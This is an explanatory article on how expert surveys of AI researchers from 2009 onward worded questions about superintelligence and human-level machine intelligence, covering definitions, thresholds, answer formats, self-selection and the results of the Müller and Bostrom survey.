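# How expert surveys of AI researchers have worded questions about superintelligence

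## What a survey question about superintelligence has to specify

A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond human ability across most or nearly all fields. AI researchers disagree about when machines will reach that level, and some doubt they ever will. Since 2009, several groups have surveyed them to measure this disagreement. Some surveys asked when superintelligence would arrive. Others asked respondents to assume that AI had already reached roughly human level, known in the surveys as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and estimate how likely superintelligence would be within a set number of years after that.

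These are different questions, and they differ in more than the date. "When will superintelligence arrive?" has no definite answer until whoever writes the question has settled six things:

1. The threshold: how far beyond humans the machine must be.
2. The breadth: in how many activities it must excel, and which ones.
3. The comparison standard: a typical worker, every living human, or the best human brains.
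4. The starting point: today, or the day human-level AI arrives.
5. The answer format: a year, a probability, or a box to tick.
6. The assumptions: what respondents should take for granted, such as that no catastrophe halts science.

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* sorts unclear wording into four types, and a carelessly worded question about superintelligence can have all four. "Far beyond" is vague. "Humans" is ambiguous because it can mean people in general or every person. "Most fields" is underspecified without a list of fields. The answer depends on context if one expert assumes peace while another allows for a nuclear war.

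### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea is older than the surveys. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, suggests that the mathematician I. J. Good may have been the first to state its essentials. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". He also thought it fairly probable that, once someone could build a machine with ordinary human intellect, an ultraintelligent one would cost only twice as much.

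Good's argument joins a claim about what a machine can do to a claim about how fast progress will go, and a survey has to pull the two apart. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a program that does research about as well as an average scientist. Technology might advance ten times faster than before, and still no single system would be much cleverer than a person. The reverse could happen too. A machine might outclass everybody while its owners forbid it to work on AI, or it might decline the job: Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to be out of work. (He didn't think this much of an obstacle, since the machine could improve itself instead.)

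Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which human-level machines design faster processors, run on them, and so design the next ones sooner. He treats the two as logically independent and does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and asked about progress and ability in separate questions. For the 30 years after HLMI, the median response was 80% for explosive progress and 60% for machines vastly better than humans.

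### Bostrom's two definitions

Survey writers have drawn on two definitions by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to specify the machine's ability. The older one, from his essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), describes a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Oren Etzioni told the senior AI researchers he polled in 2016 that this was the definition in Bostrom's book, which came out sixteen years after the essay.

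Chapter 2 of Bostrom's 2014 book gives its own tentative definition, under which a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The survey report *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes this definition at the start.

| | 1998 essay | 2014 book |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "much smarter than" | "greatly exceeds" |
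| Quality to compare | smartness | "cognitive performance" |
| Comparison standard | "the best human brains" | "humans" |
| Breadth | "practically every field" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Abilities named | scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills | none |

Neither wording gives a number or an example for the threshold, which leaves room for very different readings. Chalmers offers a firmer version, in which a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. One expert could read "much smarter" that way while another takes it to mean the gap between a good physicist and Einstein, and both readings would fit the words.

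The wordings differ most in their standard of comparison. Suppose a program writes far better legal briefs than an ordinary lawyer but worse ones than the twenty best lawyers alive, and the same holds in every other field. That program greatly exceeds "humans" in the everyday sense of the word, but it is not smarter than the best human brains, let alone much smarter. Bostrom probably didn't intend the weaker standard, since he writes elsewhere in the same book that superintelligences "greatly outperform the best current human minds" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). But a respondent who sees only the chapter 2 sentence can't know that.

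"Practically every" and "virtually all" are interchangeable, but the difference in nouns matters more. "Domains of interest" leaves open whose interest counts, and "cognitive" excludes feats of strength and probably most feats of dexterity. The older wording doesn't exclude physical abilities, though the abilities it names are all mental. Those examples also make it stricter in another way. A machine that proved theorems brilliantly but had no tact or judgment would plainly fall short of the older wording, while someone could argue that it met the 2014 one.

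Both definitions deliberately leave some things out. In the 1998 essay, Bostrom allows a superintelligence to be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he takes no position on whether it is conscious. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, he argues, they are not intellects and in some fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". *AI as IA* (2025) points out that Bostrom also allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one cognitive area and are useless outside it. Without the breadth requirement, chess programs have been superintelligent for decades.

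### One system under several definitions

A hypothetical AI system is far better than any human at most desk jobs, including programming, drafting contracts, planning experiments and negotiating by telephone. It is poor at manual work and cannot wire a house or lift a patient out of bed.

This machine is not ultraintelligent by Good's definition, because he required *all* intellectual activities and it leads only in most. It is arguably a superintelligence by the 2014 definition, provided that it does few enough desk jobs badly to satisfy "virtually all" and that electrical wiring is not a cognitive domain. The 1998 definition is harder to apply. The machine fails if surgery and carpentry count as fields, but it may pass if being "smarter" in carpentry means knowing what to do and doesn't require the hands to do it.

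Surveys often ask about professions instead of fields, which creates a different ambiguity. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that greatly surpass every human in "most professions", and later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most". It could mean most of the occupations on a list or the occupations in which most people work. In a country where most people farm or build, a system might meet the first definition but not the second, while elsewhere the reverse might be true.

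The human level itself is the strangest case. For Grace and colleagues, HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Taken literally, that includes manual jobs such as wiring a house. If no other machine can do those jobs, a world with our system has not reached HLMI, even though it already has a superintelligence by a fair reading of Bostrom's 2014 definition. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, observes that the first machine at least as good as a human at every mental skill would in practice be much better at many of them, so it might look "very super-human" as soon as it arrived.

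### Starting points and assumptions

That matters because of the fourth choice, the starting point. In a date question, respondents estimate the year superintelligence will arrive, or how many years from now. In a lag question, they estimate how likely it is to arrive within a set period, such as 2 or 30 years, after human-level AI (HLMI) exists. If the definition of HLMI covers every task and the definition of superintelligence covers only most of them, superintelligence can come first, and then there is no lag to estimate.

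An answer to a lag question is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. If human-level AI appears in 40 of 100 equally likely futures, and superintelligence follows within 30 years in 20 of those 40, the conditional probability is 20 out of 40, or 50%. The probability of the whole sequence is 20 out of 100, or 20%. An expert who thinks human-level AI very unlikely can therefore give a high answer to a lag question without contradiction, and quoting that answer as the expert's probability of superintelligence leaves out the condition.

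Expert surveys commonly ask respondents to assume that something is true before they answer a question. The environmental health guide describes a study of ultrafine particles in which researchers told experts to assume that exposure causes cardiac events, then asked how likely various mechanisms were.

Date questions usually carry a condition too, though it is less visible. Müller and Bostrom, like Grace and colleagues, asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" when estimating when HLMI would arrive. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance of some milestone by 2050 on that assumption. If she also sees a 20% chance of a major disruption, and thinks a disruption would rule out the milestone by then, her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%.

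The phrase's scope is not obvious. It certainly covers a world war, but less clearly an international ban on advanced AI, since a supporter of the ban would hardly call it negative. Chalmers is more explicit in his own argument, which holds "absent defeaters", and he lists the defeaters: disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Etzioni stated no assumption in his poll, so each respondent had to decide whether to count wars and bans.

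Grace and colleagues add the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" to their definition of HLMI, so a machine that could do every job counts as soon as someone could build it, even if hospitals and law firms take another twenty years to buy one.

### Years, probabilities and boxes

Once a survey has defined the event, it needs answers in a form that can be combined. Surveys usually report the median, the middle value when the answers are sorted. If five experts answer 2035, 2040, 2050, 2080 and 2500, the median is 2050. The mean, or average, is 2141, later than four of the five answers, because one person wrote 2500. AI forecasts are usually skewed this way because respondents can name a year in the distant future but not one in the past. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2040, and the mean was 2081.

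Answers of "never" complicate both measures. Suppose two more experts join the five and both answer "never". If the surveyor leaves these answers out, as Müller and Bostrom did in their survey, the median stays at 2050. If the surveyor ranks them after every year, the median becomes 2080.

A single year also doesn't show how sure the expert is, so several surveys ask for three points on a probability curve. Suppose an expert gives superintelligence a 10% chance within 5 years, 25% within 10, 50% within 20, 80% within 50 and 90% within 80. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the surveyor supplies 10%, 50% and 90%, and the expert answers 5, 20 and 80 years. In the fixed-years framing, the surveyor supplies 10, 20 and 50 years, and the expert answers 25%, 50% and 80%. A perfectly consistent expert would describe the same curve either way, but real respondents give later dates in the fixed-years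 framing, so Grace and colleagues put each version to half of their sample. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) also used both framings, for a question about machine experience.

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve through each person's three points, average the curves, and report the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50% as their headline date. Taking the median of the same answers can give a different date. Suppose three experts reach 50% at 10, 20 and 200 years, which makes the median 20. At year 20 their curves might stand at 70%, 50% and 3%. The average is 41%, so the combined forecast reaches 50% after year 20.

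Multiple choice is the easiest format to answer and provides the least information. Etzioni offered four options, one of them "In more than 25 years". An expert who expects superintelligence in 26 years chooses the same option as one who expects it in 600. If more than half of the respondents choose it, the median is more than 25 years, but readers can't tell how much more.

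## Surveys and interviews in the AGI community, 2009 to 2012

The earliest polls of AI researchers asked when machines would reach the human level, but not what might come after. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years they expected to wait for "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom read five points off his graph: nobody answered 5 years, 1% answered 10, 17% answered 20, 19% answered 50 and 25% answered more than 50. Those figures add up to 62%, and Müller and Bostrom don't account for the rest.

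Michie also asked about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied thought the risk negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial. The question wasn't specifically about superintelligence, because people could put a machine of middling ability in charge of an army or a bank, and a far more intelligent machine might never try to take control.

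In 2006, the organizers of the AI@50 conference at Dartmouth College polled their audience with multiple-choice questions and wireless voting devices. In one question, they asked for the earliest date at which machines could "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". "Every other aspect" is a very broad requirement, so someone who expected machines to outdo people at all paid work could still vote "never" if they thought no machine would ever feel grief or understand humor.

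In 2007, the futurist Bruce Klein ran an informal web poll with one question, "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey*, his 888 respondents were "friends" of an unspecified kind, and about half of them gave a date before 2050. The question doesn't specify by how much AI must surpass the human level, so a machine slightly better than a person would count. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) wrote that most of Klein's respondents expected *human-level* AI within half a century. This change in wording matters little because Klein's question was so loose, but it would have been seriously misleading if he had asked about machines vastly better than people.

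### The AGI-09 survey

Goertzel and colleagues had run their own survey in March 2009, at the AGI-09 conference in Washington. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and researchers who use the term mostly want to build human-level AI directly instead of improving programs for single tasks. Twenty-one participants filled in the questionnaire on paper and gave their names. Eleven worked in academia, including six PhD students. The others included three research leaders at independent organizations and one patent attorney.

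The questionnaire asked when AI would reach each of four milestones. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, respondents gave a best guess and also the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, list the median dates for three of the milestones:

| Milestone | Wording | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | "carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human" | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
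| Third grade | "solving problems as well as a third grade elementary school student" | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Nobel | "performing Nobel-quality scientific work" | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

The 50% column is based on the assumption that a best guess is the year with even odds, but AI Impacts noticed that one respondent seemed to mean something else by "best guess".

The fourth milestone was "going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence". In their article, Goertzel and colleagues don't specify how far beyond, in how many fields or compared with whom. AI Impacts discusses what respondents might have understood by "Turing test" but doesn't define "superhuman" either.

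Even a familiar term like "Turing test" needed explaining. Some participants asked which version the survey meant, and the surveyors told them to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might fool people for five minutes. Participants could still picture different judges. One respondent wrote in a blog post, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), that he had always pictured judges who knew enough about psychiatry, the brain and AI to catch a lesser mind quickly. Such a panel would fail machines that an ordinary person might happily chat with for an hour.

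Another blog post about the article, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), gives a count of the answers about superhuman AI. Of the 21 respondents, eleven expected it by the 2040s, nine answered "never", and one gave a later date or none. If "never" counts as later than every year, the median falls in the 2040s or earlier, but it would have been "never" if two of the eleven had given that answer.

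Nine such answers look odd at a conference of people trying to build general AI. Some of the nine may have thought that machines would stop at roughly the human level. Others may have expected machines to be much better than people at most things but reserved "superhuman" for something godlike, and only a definition of the word could have separated the two groups. At the other extreme, destinyland reported in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the news site Slashdot, that seven respondents expected Nobel-quality AI within 20 years and that five expected superhuman intelligence to accompany it. Those five apparently saw little or no gap between Nobel-quality and superhuman AI.

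Sandberg and Bostrom's report and Müller and Bostrom's both recount the AGI-09 results, but they give dates for only the first three milestones. Neither mentions that the survey also asked about superintelligence.

Respondents disagreed about the order of those three milestones but agreed that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as the others. One thought that Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because to pass for human a machine must "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another pointed out that it would also have to fake irrationality and emotions. A third thought that better language processing might get a program through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a child.

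The argument about hiding superiorities fits poorly with the consensus. A machine that has to hide abilities to pass the Turing test already surpasses people in some ways, and a machine could far surpass people without learning to imitate boredom. On that view, superhuman AI might well arrive before any machine passed the test. Yet nobody put it first, perhaps because "superhuman" sounds like the final stage.

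The survey also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. A typo changed the figure to $1 billion in some copies, which could easily have ruined the comparison, but the predictions moved by only a few years. Many respondents thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected so much money to slow the field down, because scholars "would focus on making money and administration". Goertzel and colleagues think these answers are sincere, since the respondents stood to gain from more funding. That's reasonable, though people who work in small groups outside the mainstream also have a motive to believe that small groups can make the breakthroughs.

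Another question was about the risk of harm to humanity from the first machine to pass a Turing test. Four respondents put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whether an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the machine. These estimates are for a machine that can hold a conversation, so they don't apply to a superintelligence.

### The Winter Intelligence survey

Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at the Winter Intelligence conference, held in January 2011 by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. They got 35 questionnaires back, a response rate of about 41%. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from fields as distant as literature and sustainable development, so this can hardly be called a survey of AI researchers.

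The questionnaire defined a human-level machine intelligence as one that can "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including tasks that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. That list is almost the same as the one in Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence, but a superintelligence must also surpass the best human brains.

"Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. The years given for the 50% mark ranged from 2030 to 3050. Two of the 35 respondents implied that human-level AI would never happen, and three more implied that its eventual probability was between 50% and 90%.

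The survey has no question about when machines would surpass human-level intelligence, or how soon after reaching it, so the 2050 median is a date for human-level AI only. Going beyond human level is mentioned only in brackets, in a question about the consequences of "human-level (and beyond human-level) machine intelligence". Respondents gave a single set of probabilities for both, over outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and many put substantial weight on both extremes. They might well have answered that way because they expected human-level AI to be useful and superintelligence to be a disaster, or because they were unsure about both.

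Sandberg and Bostrom also asked respondents what milestone would make them expect human-level AI within five years. The answers included the intelligence of a rat, an emulation of a whole dog, a toddler, and AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. A respondent who gave the last answer evidently expected AI to begin surpassing humans in some fields before it matched ordinary people in others.

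### What small, self-selected groups can show

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take their results "with a large grain of salt", partly because some participants had come in groups and presumably shared opinions. Sandberg, writing as Anders3 (2011), added in his blog post *When will we get our robot overlords?* that the study "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noticed that its results fit those of AGI-09 and Klein's poll, and suggested that this was because people who answer such surveys seem to share "a fairly similar mental model". If so, the agreement between the surveys is weak evidence, because all three asked people who already thought alike.

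Chance alone makes the small samples imprecise. Nine "never" answers out of 21 is 43%, but even if the 21 had been drawn at random from a large population of AGI researchers, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 25% to 65%. The respondent who blogged about AGI-09 noticed that 42% expected an AI to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years, while 38% expected third-grade ability in that time. He or she offered a theory to explain the difference, which amounts to one person in a group of 21.

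Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant disagreement between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics, but with six or eight people in a group, the survey could have detected only a very large difference.

A larger sample would still have selection bias, since people go to AGI conferences because they think AGI is worth working on. AI Impacts considers the AGI-09 participants "probably highly selected for being optimistic" about timing. A commenter on the LessWrong page *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* suggested a subtler bias. He recalled a survey at an AGI conference in which forecasts peaked within the next few decades, during the respondents' remaining careers, and then fell off rapidly. He suspected that some researchers thought their own approach had a good chance and that if they couldn't do it, nobody could. The AGI-09 answers about superhuman AI have a similar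 pattern, with eleven dates by the 2040s, nine "never" answers and at most one in between.

Another commenter replied that, in his experience, the more people study the AGI literature, the sooner they expect AGI, even if they hope it is far away. Knowledge may shorten forecasts, or people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to read about it. A survey at an AGI conference can't distinguish between these explanations.

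How much this matters depends on which claim the survey is used to support. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) conclude that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. To support that conclusion, it may be enough that some informed specialists believe in the possibility and can give reasons. In their magazine article, the same researchers went further and wrote that their results broadly concur with AI@50's. But only 23 of the 123 voters at AI@50 (19%) expected machines to simulate human intelligence within 50 years. Some of the gap between the two surveys' results may come from who was asked, and some from the phrase "every other aspect" in AI@50's question. Separating these effects requires a survey that puts identical questions to different groups, as Müller and Bostrom later did with an AGI group and three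 others.

### Kruel's interviews

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, a member of the discussion site LessWrong, began emailing academics and other specialists to ask what they thought about AI and its risks. AI Impacts, in *Kruel AI Interviews*, counts 37 interviewees and guesses that he finished in 2012, while Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series to 2011–2013. Kruel reported early on that most of the experts he had emailed had not replied, and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their answers.

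He asked for the years by which human-level AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, and 20 people gave all three. The medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. These exclude people who would not answer in that form, at least three of whom expected a longer wait. John Tromp, a computer scientist who works on board games, thought computers would master only specialized tasks in his lifetime, which he expected to last about another 40 years. Michael Dyer, a language-processing researcher, added at least 50 years to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of mid-century. The theorist Peter Gacs gave an estimate only for the 90% level, of at least 80 more years.

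Kruel changed his question about superintelligence during his interview series, but every version asked for the probability that an AI would "self-modify its way up to" a far higher level in a short time. The last version is on the LessWrong wiki page *Interview series on risks from AI*.

| | Version for Jürgen Schmidhuber | Version for Abram Demski | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "a human level AI, respectively sub-human level AI" | "a human level AGI" | "roughly professional human-level competence (or better, perhaps unevenly)" in general reasoning |
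| Destination | "massive superhuman intelligence" | "massive superhuman intelligence" | "vastly superhuman capabilities" |
| Time allowed | hours or days | hours, days or under five years | hours, days or under five years |
| Hardware | unstated | human-level speed and a "100 GB Internet connection" | unstated |

Kruel added "or better, perhaps unevenly" after a reader objected that no machine would match people equally well at everything. Neither "massive" nor "vastly" was explained.

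This lag question specifies a mechanism, because it covers only improvements that the machine makes to itself. An expert who was sure that human engineers would build a superintelligence three years after the first human-level AI should have given a low answer. For the date question, Kruel also asked experts to assume that politics and the economy developed well and that no catastrophe halted progress. Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, called those assumptions unrealistic. Kruel did not repeat them in the question on self-improvement, although a war could also interrupt progress over five years.

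Kruel asked how likely a jump within hours or days would be. Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, answered "High for the next few decades", without giving a numerical probability, and explained that some of his own group's work was almost there. He was referring to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is useful. He seems to have answered how likely it was that such a jump would become possible within decades.

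Demski, then a PhD student in computer science, gave very different answers under two assumptions. He first gave a probability "very near zero" for hours, for days and for under five years, because he thought that intelligence combines knowledge with processing power and that a machine can't create more processing power by editing its own code. It might become superhuman within five years, he wrote, "but not massively". If the machine copied itself or got hold of more computers, however, he put the chances at 1% within hours, 5% within days and 90% within five years. His answer therefore depended on whether "self-modify" includes acquiring hardware. The question gave the machine an Internet connection, so it could arguably be read either way.

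Other interviewees were just as far apart.

| Interviewee | Year with a 50% chance of human-level AI | Self-improvement to a far superhuman level |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2020 | "near certainty", unless the builders use "dumb techniques" |
| Monica Anderson | 2026 | 0.00% |
| Demski | 2027 | near zero, or up to 90% with more computing power |
| Eray Ozkural | 2030 | 10% |
| Laurent Orseau | 2032 | no number; expects slow progress |
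| Korb | 2200 | about 0% for a copied brain, otherwise "hard to guess at" |

Respondents who gave early dates for human-level AI did not consistently give high answers on self-improvement. Loosemore and Anderson both worked on AGI and gave dates six years apart, but their answers on self-improvement were at opposite ends of the scale. Anderson argued that reasoning is useless without an understanding of the world, and that extra processing power adds little understanding because the world is too complex to predict. Korb expected human-level AI to take a very long time, but wrote in answer to another question that if people reached AGI through better designs, and not by copying a brain, then "the Singularity will follow".

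Ozkural's 10% depends on his own reading of "vastly" as a thousand times faster than a person. He added that within five years the AI would already outpace humans just by running on newer computers, without modifying itself. He also doubted that speed was the right measure, since an exponential increase in computing speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence.

Orseau, an AGI researcher, compared the problem to improving an emulated human brain. He argued that natural selection would probably have found any easy way to improve the software, which leaves hardware improvements at their usual pace. He did give numbers when Kruel asked whether AI would ever "overwhelmingly outperform" people in academic research. His probability that AI would vastly outperform people depended on how many domains were included. He gave 100% for some domains, saying AI already did so in chess and calculus,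 50% for "many domains" and 10% for "all domains".

Three interviewees declined to estimate the chance of rapid self-improvement. Gacs wrote that the question assumed "a particular sci-fi scenario" that he did not believe in, Tromp said only that such changes would take "plenty of real-life interaction", and Dyer left a dash. These responses are not enough to class all three as sceptics, because Tromp and Gacs gave timescales when Kruel asked how much harder it would be, once human-level AI existed, for "humans and/or AIs" to build something substantially better. That question has a lower threshold and no deadline, and it counts improvements made by people. Tromp answered "Not much" and guessed a decade or two. Gacs, who thought that machines were already ahead in some areas, said 30 years.

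## Müller and Bostrom's question about greatly surpassing every human in most professions

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom sent a short online questionnaire to four groups of people who work on AI or write about it. All four groups got the same questions, so the differences between their answers must come from who they were or how they understood the words.

| Group | Who they were | When they got it | Replies |
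|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, in Thessaloniki | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) |
| AGI | Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, in Oxford | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) |

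Müller and Bostrom counted 170 replies in total from 549 people, or 31%. The true number of respondents is probably a little lower, because anyone in two groups was counted once in each.

The PT-AI participants were mostly theorists, and many of them distrusted claims that progress in AI would be easy. Most of the AGI participants did technical work. The TOP100 authors also worked mostly on technical AI. They were older than the average academic, and many were in the United States.

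Müller had organized the Thessaloniki conference, and he and Bostrom had organized one of the Oxford conferences and hosted the other. Those two groups therefore knew who was writing to them and replied much more often. As a result, the AGI group sent 42% of the replies and the most cited authors only 17%. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) gives this imbalance as a reason for surveying a larger sample of experts, and mentions Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll as another attempt to test the results.

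### A new term for the human level

The surveyors wanted to avoid terms such as "artificial intelligence", "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which would associate the questionnaire with a particular camp. In his book, Bostrom says he dropped "singularity" because people had used it in too many senses and it had acquired an "aura of techno-utopian connotations". The surveyors thought "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and would put some people off. So they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as machine intelligence able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

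Müller and Bostrom's neutral vocabulary was mostly limited to this definition. The questionnaire was titled "Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence", but the invitation mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence*. Respondents had therefore probably seen that word before they reached a question that doesn't use it, and those who knew Bostrom's work may have answered with his definition of superintelligence in mind.

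One expert wrote back that they couldn't say what a "typical human" was, and the surveyors had to persuade them to take part. The objection was reasonable. A typical human can't draft a merger agreement, so on a literal reading, a machine that drafts one badly is already as good as a typical human. The surveyors probably meant a typical lawyer, which would require the machine to be competent, but the definition doesn't make that clear. An expert who took the literal reading should have expected HLMI sooner and a longer gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

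According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, Grace and colleagues later changed the definition of HLMI, partly because they also worried that people had taken the older one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

Müller and Bostrom used the word "most" to say how many professions the superintelligence question covers. They had also used it in the definition of HLMI, where they thought they should perhaps have explained it.

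### The superintelligence question, phrase by phrase

For this question, respondents had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". They then used a menu with 1% steps to choose the probability that there would be "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within 2 years of HLMI, and the probability that there would be within 30 years.

| | HLMI | The superintelligence question | Bostrom's 2014 definition |
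|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "at least as well as" | "greatly surpasses" | "greatly exceeds" |
| Comparison standard | "a typical human" | "every human" | "humans" |
| Breadth | "most human professions" | "most professions" | "virtually all domains of interest" |
| Quality to compare | carrying out a profession | "performance" | "cognitive performance" |

Moving from HLMI to superintelligence raises the requirement from matching a typical human to greatly surpassing every human, but both definitions cover most professions. A machine that starts level with a typical accountant must become far better than the best accountant alive, but it doesn't have to learn a new profession. An expert who thinks machines won't be able to do nursing or plumbing for another century can ignore both, as long as such jobs are in the minority.

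How long AI would take to get from the level of a typical accountant to that of the best one depends on how far apart they are. Bostrom thinks the range of human ability is narrow. In his 2015 TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcribed on Amara), he imagined AI taking many years to reach the level of a mouse, then of a chimpanzee, then of a village idiot, and passing the physicist Ed Witten "a few moments later". Replacing "a typical human" with "every human" hardly changes the question for someone who shares that view, but someone who thinks a great physicist is much further from an average one could expect that step to take up most of the 30 years.

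Bostrom's 2014 definition, quoted in the paper's introduction, requires far more breadth than the question does. A machine that far outdoes the best people in 60% of professions and is useless in the rest would meet the survey's description but not Bostrom's, which requires superiority in "virtually all" domains. The survey's comparison standard looks stricter than the book's, although Bostrom seems to have meant the best human minds in both. If so, breadth is the main difference, and it makes the survey's machine easier to build. Leaving manual work aside, respondents should therefore have given probabilities at least as high as they would have given for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

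The article's text has "every human", but the questionnaire in its appendix has "any human". The appendix reproduces a web page printed on November 26, 2012, the month the first group received the survey, so respondents probably saw "any". The two words mean the same thing in this sentence, just as "taller than any boy in the class" means taller than every boy in it. Few readers would think that surpassing a single human was enough.

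Both versions could also be read as comparing the machine with one person at a time across all professions. Suppose a machine is exactly as good as an average practitioner in each of 1,000 professions. The world's best surgeon beats it at surgery, but she knows nothing about patent law or tuning pianos, and the machine easily outdoes her in most of the other 999. The same is true of every other person, so in a sense this machine greatly surpasses every human in most professions. On that reading, HLMI would be superintelligent as soon as it arrived, and the probability of superintelligence within 2 years should be close to 100%. The median answer was 10%, so most respondents evidently took the question to be about machines that beat the best practitioners at their own jobs, as the surveyors intended.

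"Greatly" is hard to apply to jobs with a natural ceiling. If a proofreader catches every error, a machine can greatly surpass them only by being faster or cheaper, and the question leaves unclear whether "performance" includes speed and cost. An expert who excluded both and thought most professions have such a ceiling could have given a low probability while expecting machines of enormous ability.

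The question also includes no assumption about disruption. The HLMI question included one, but only "for the purposes of this question". An expert who expected governments to ban further development once HLMI existed could therefore give a lower probability for the 30-year period, unless they carried the assumption over from the HLMI question.

### The answers

The median respondent gave superintelligence a 10% chance within 2 years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30 years. These are the medians for each group, along with the years by which they gave HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance:

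| Group | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | HLMI, 90% | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The groups disagreed much less about when HLMI would arrive than about how likely superintelligence was to follow it. Their median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI are all between 2040 and 2050, and the mean dates for the AGI group and the most cited authors are a year apart, at 2073 and 2072. But the AGI group's median probability of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI is 90%, while the most cited authors' is 50%. As with the AGI-09 survey, either knowledge or self-selection could explain the AGI group's higher answers. Its members also answered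 about ten days after the conferences, one of which was about the impacts and risks of general AI, so the subject was fresh in their minds.

Individual answers varied even more. The mean for 30 years was 62%, well below the median of 75%, because a minority gave very low answers. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 35 percentage points. A group split evenly between answers of 27% and 97% would have had the same mean and standard deviation. For 2 years, the mean was 19% and the standard deviation 24 points.

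In the HLMI question, respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Two ticked "never" for a 10% chance, seven for a 50% chance and 28 for a 90% chance. Ticking it for 90% means that the probability of HLMI will never get that high, though HLMI could still be possible. The median date for a 90% chance, 2075, excludes the "never" answers. If the 28 count as later than every year, the median falls about 60% of the way through the dated answers instead of halfway, which puts it after 2075. Including the seven would change the median for a 50% chance little.

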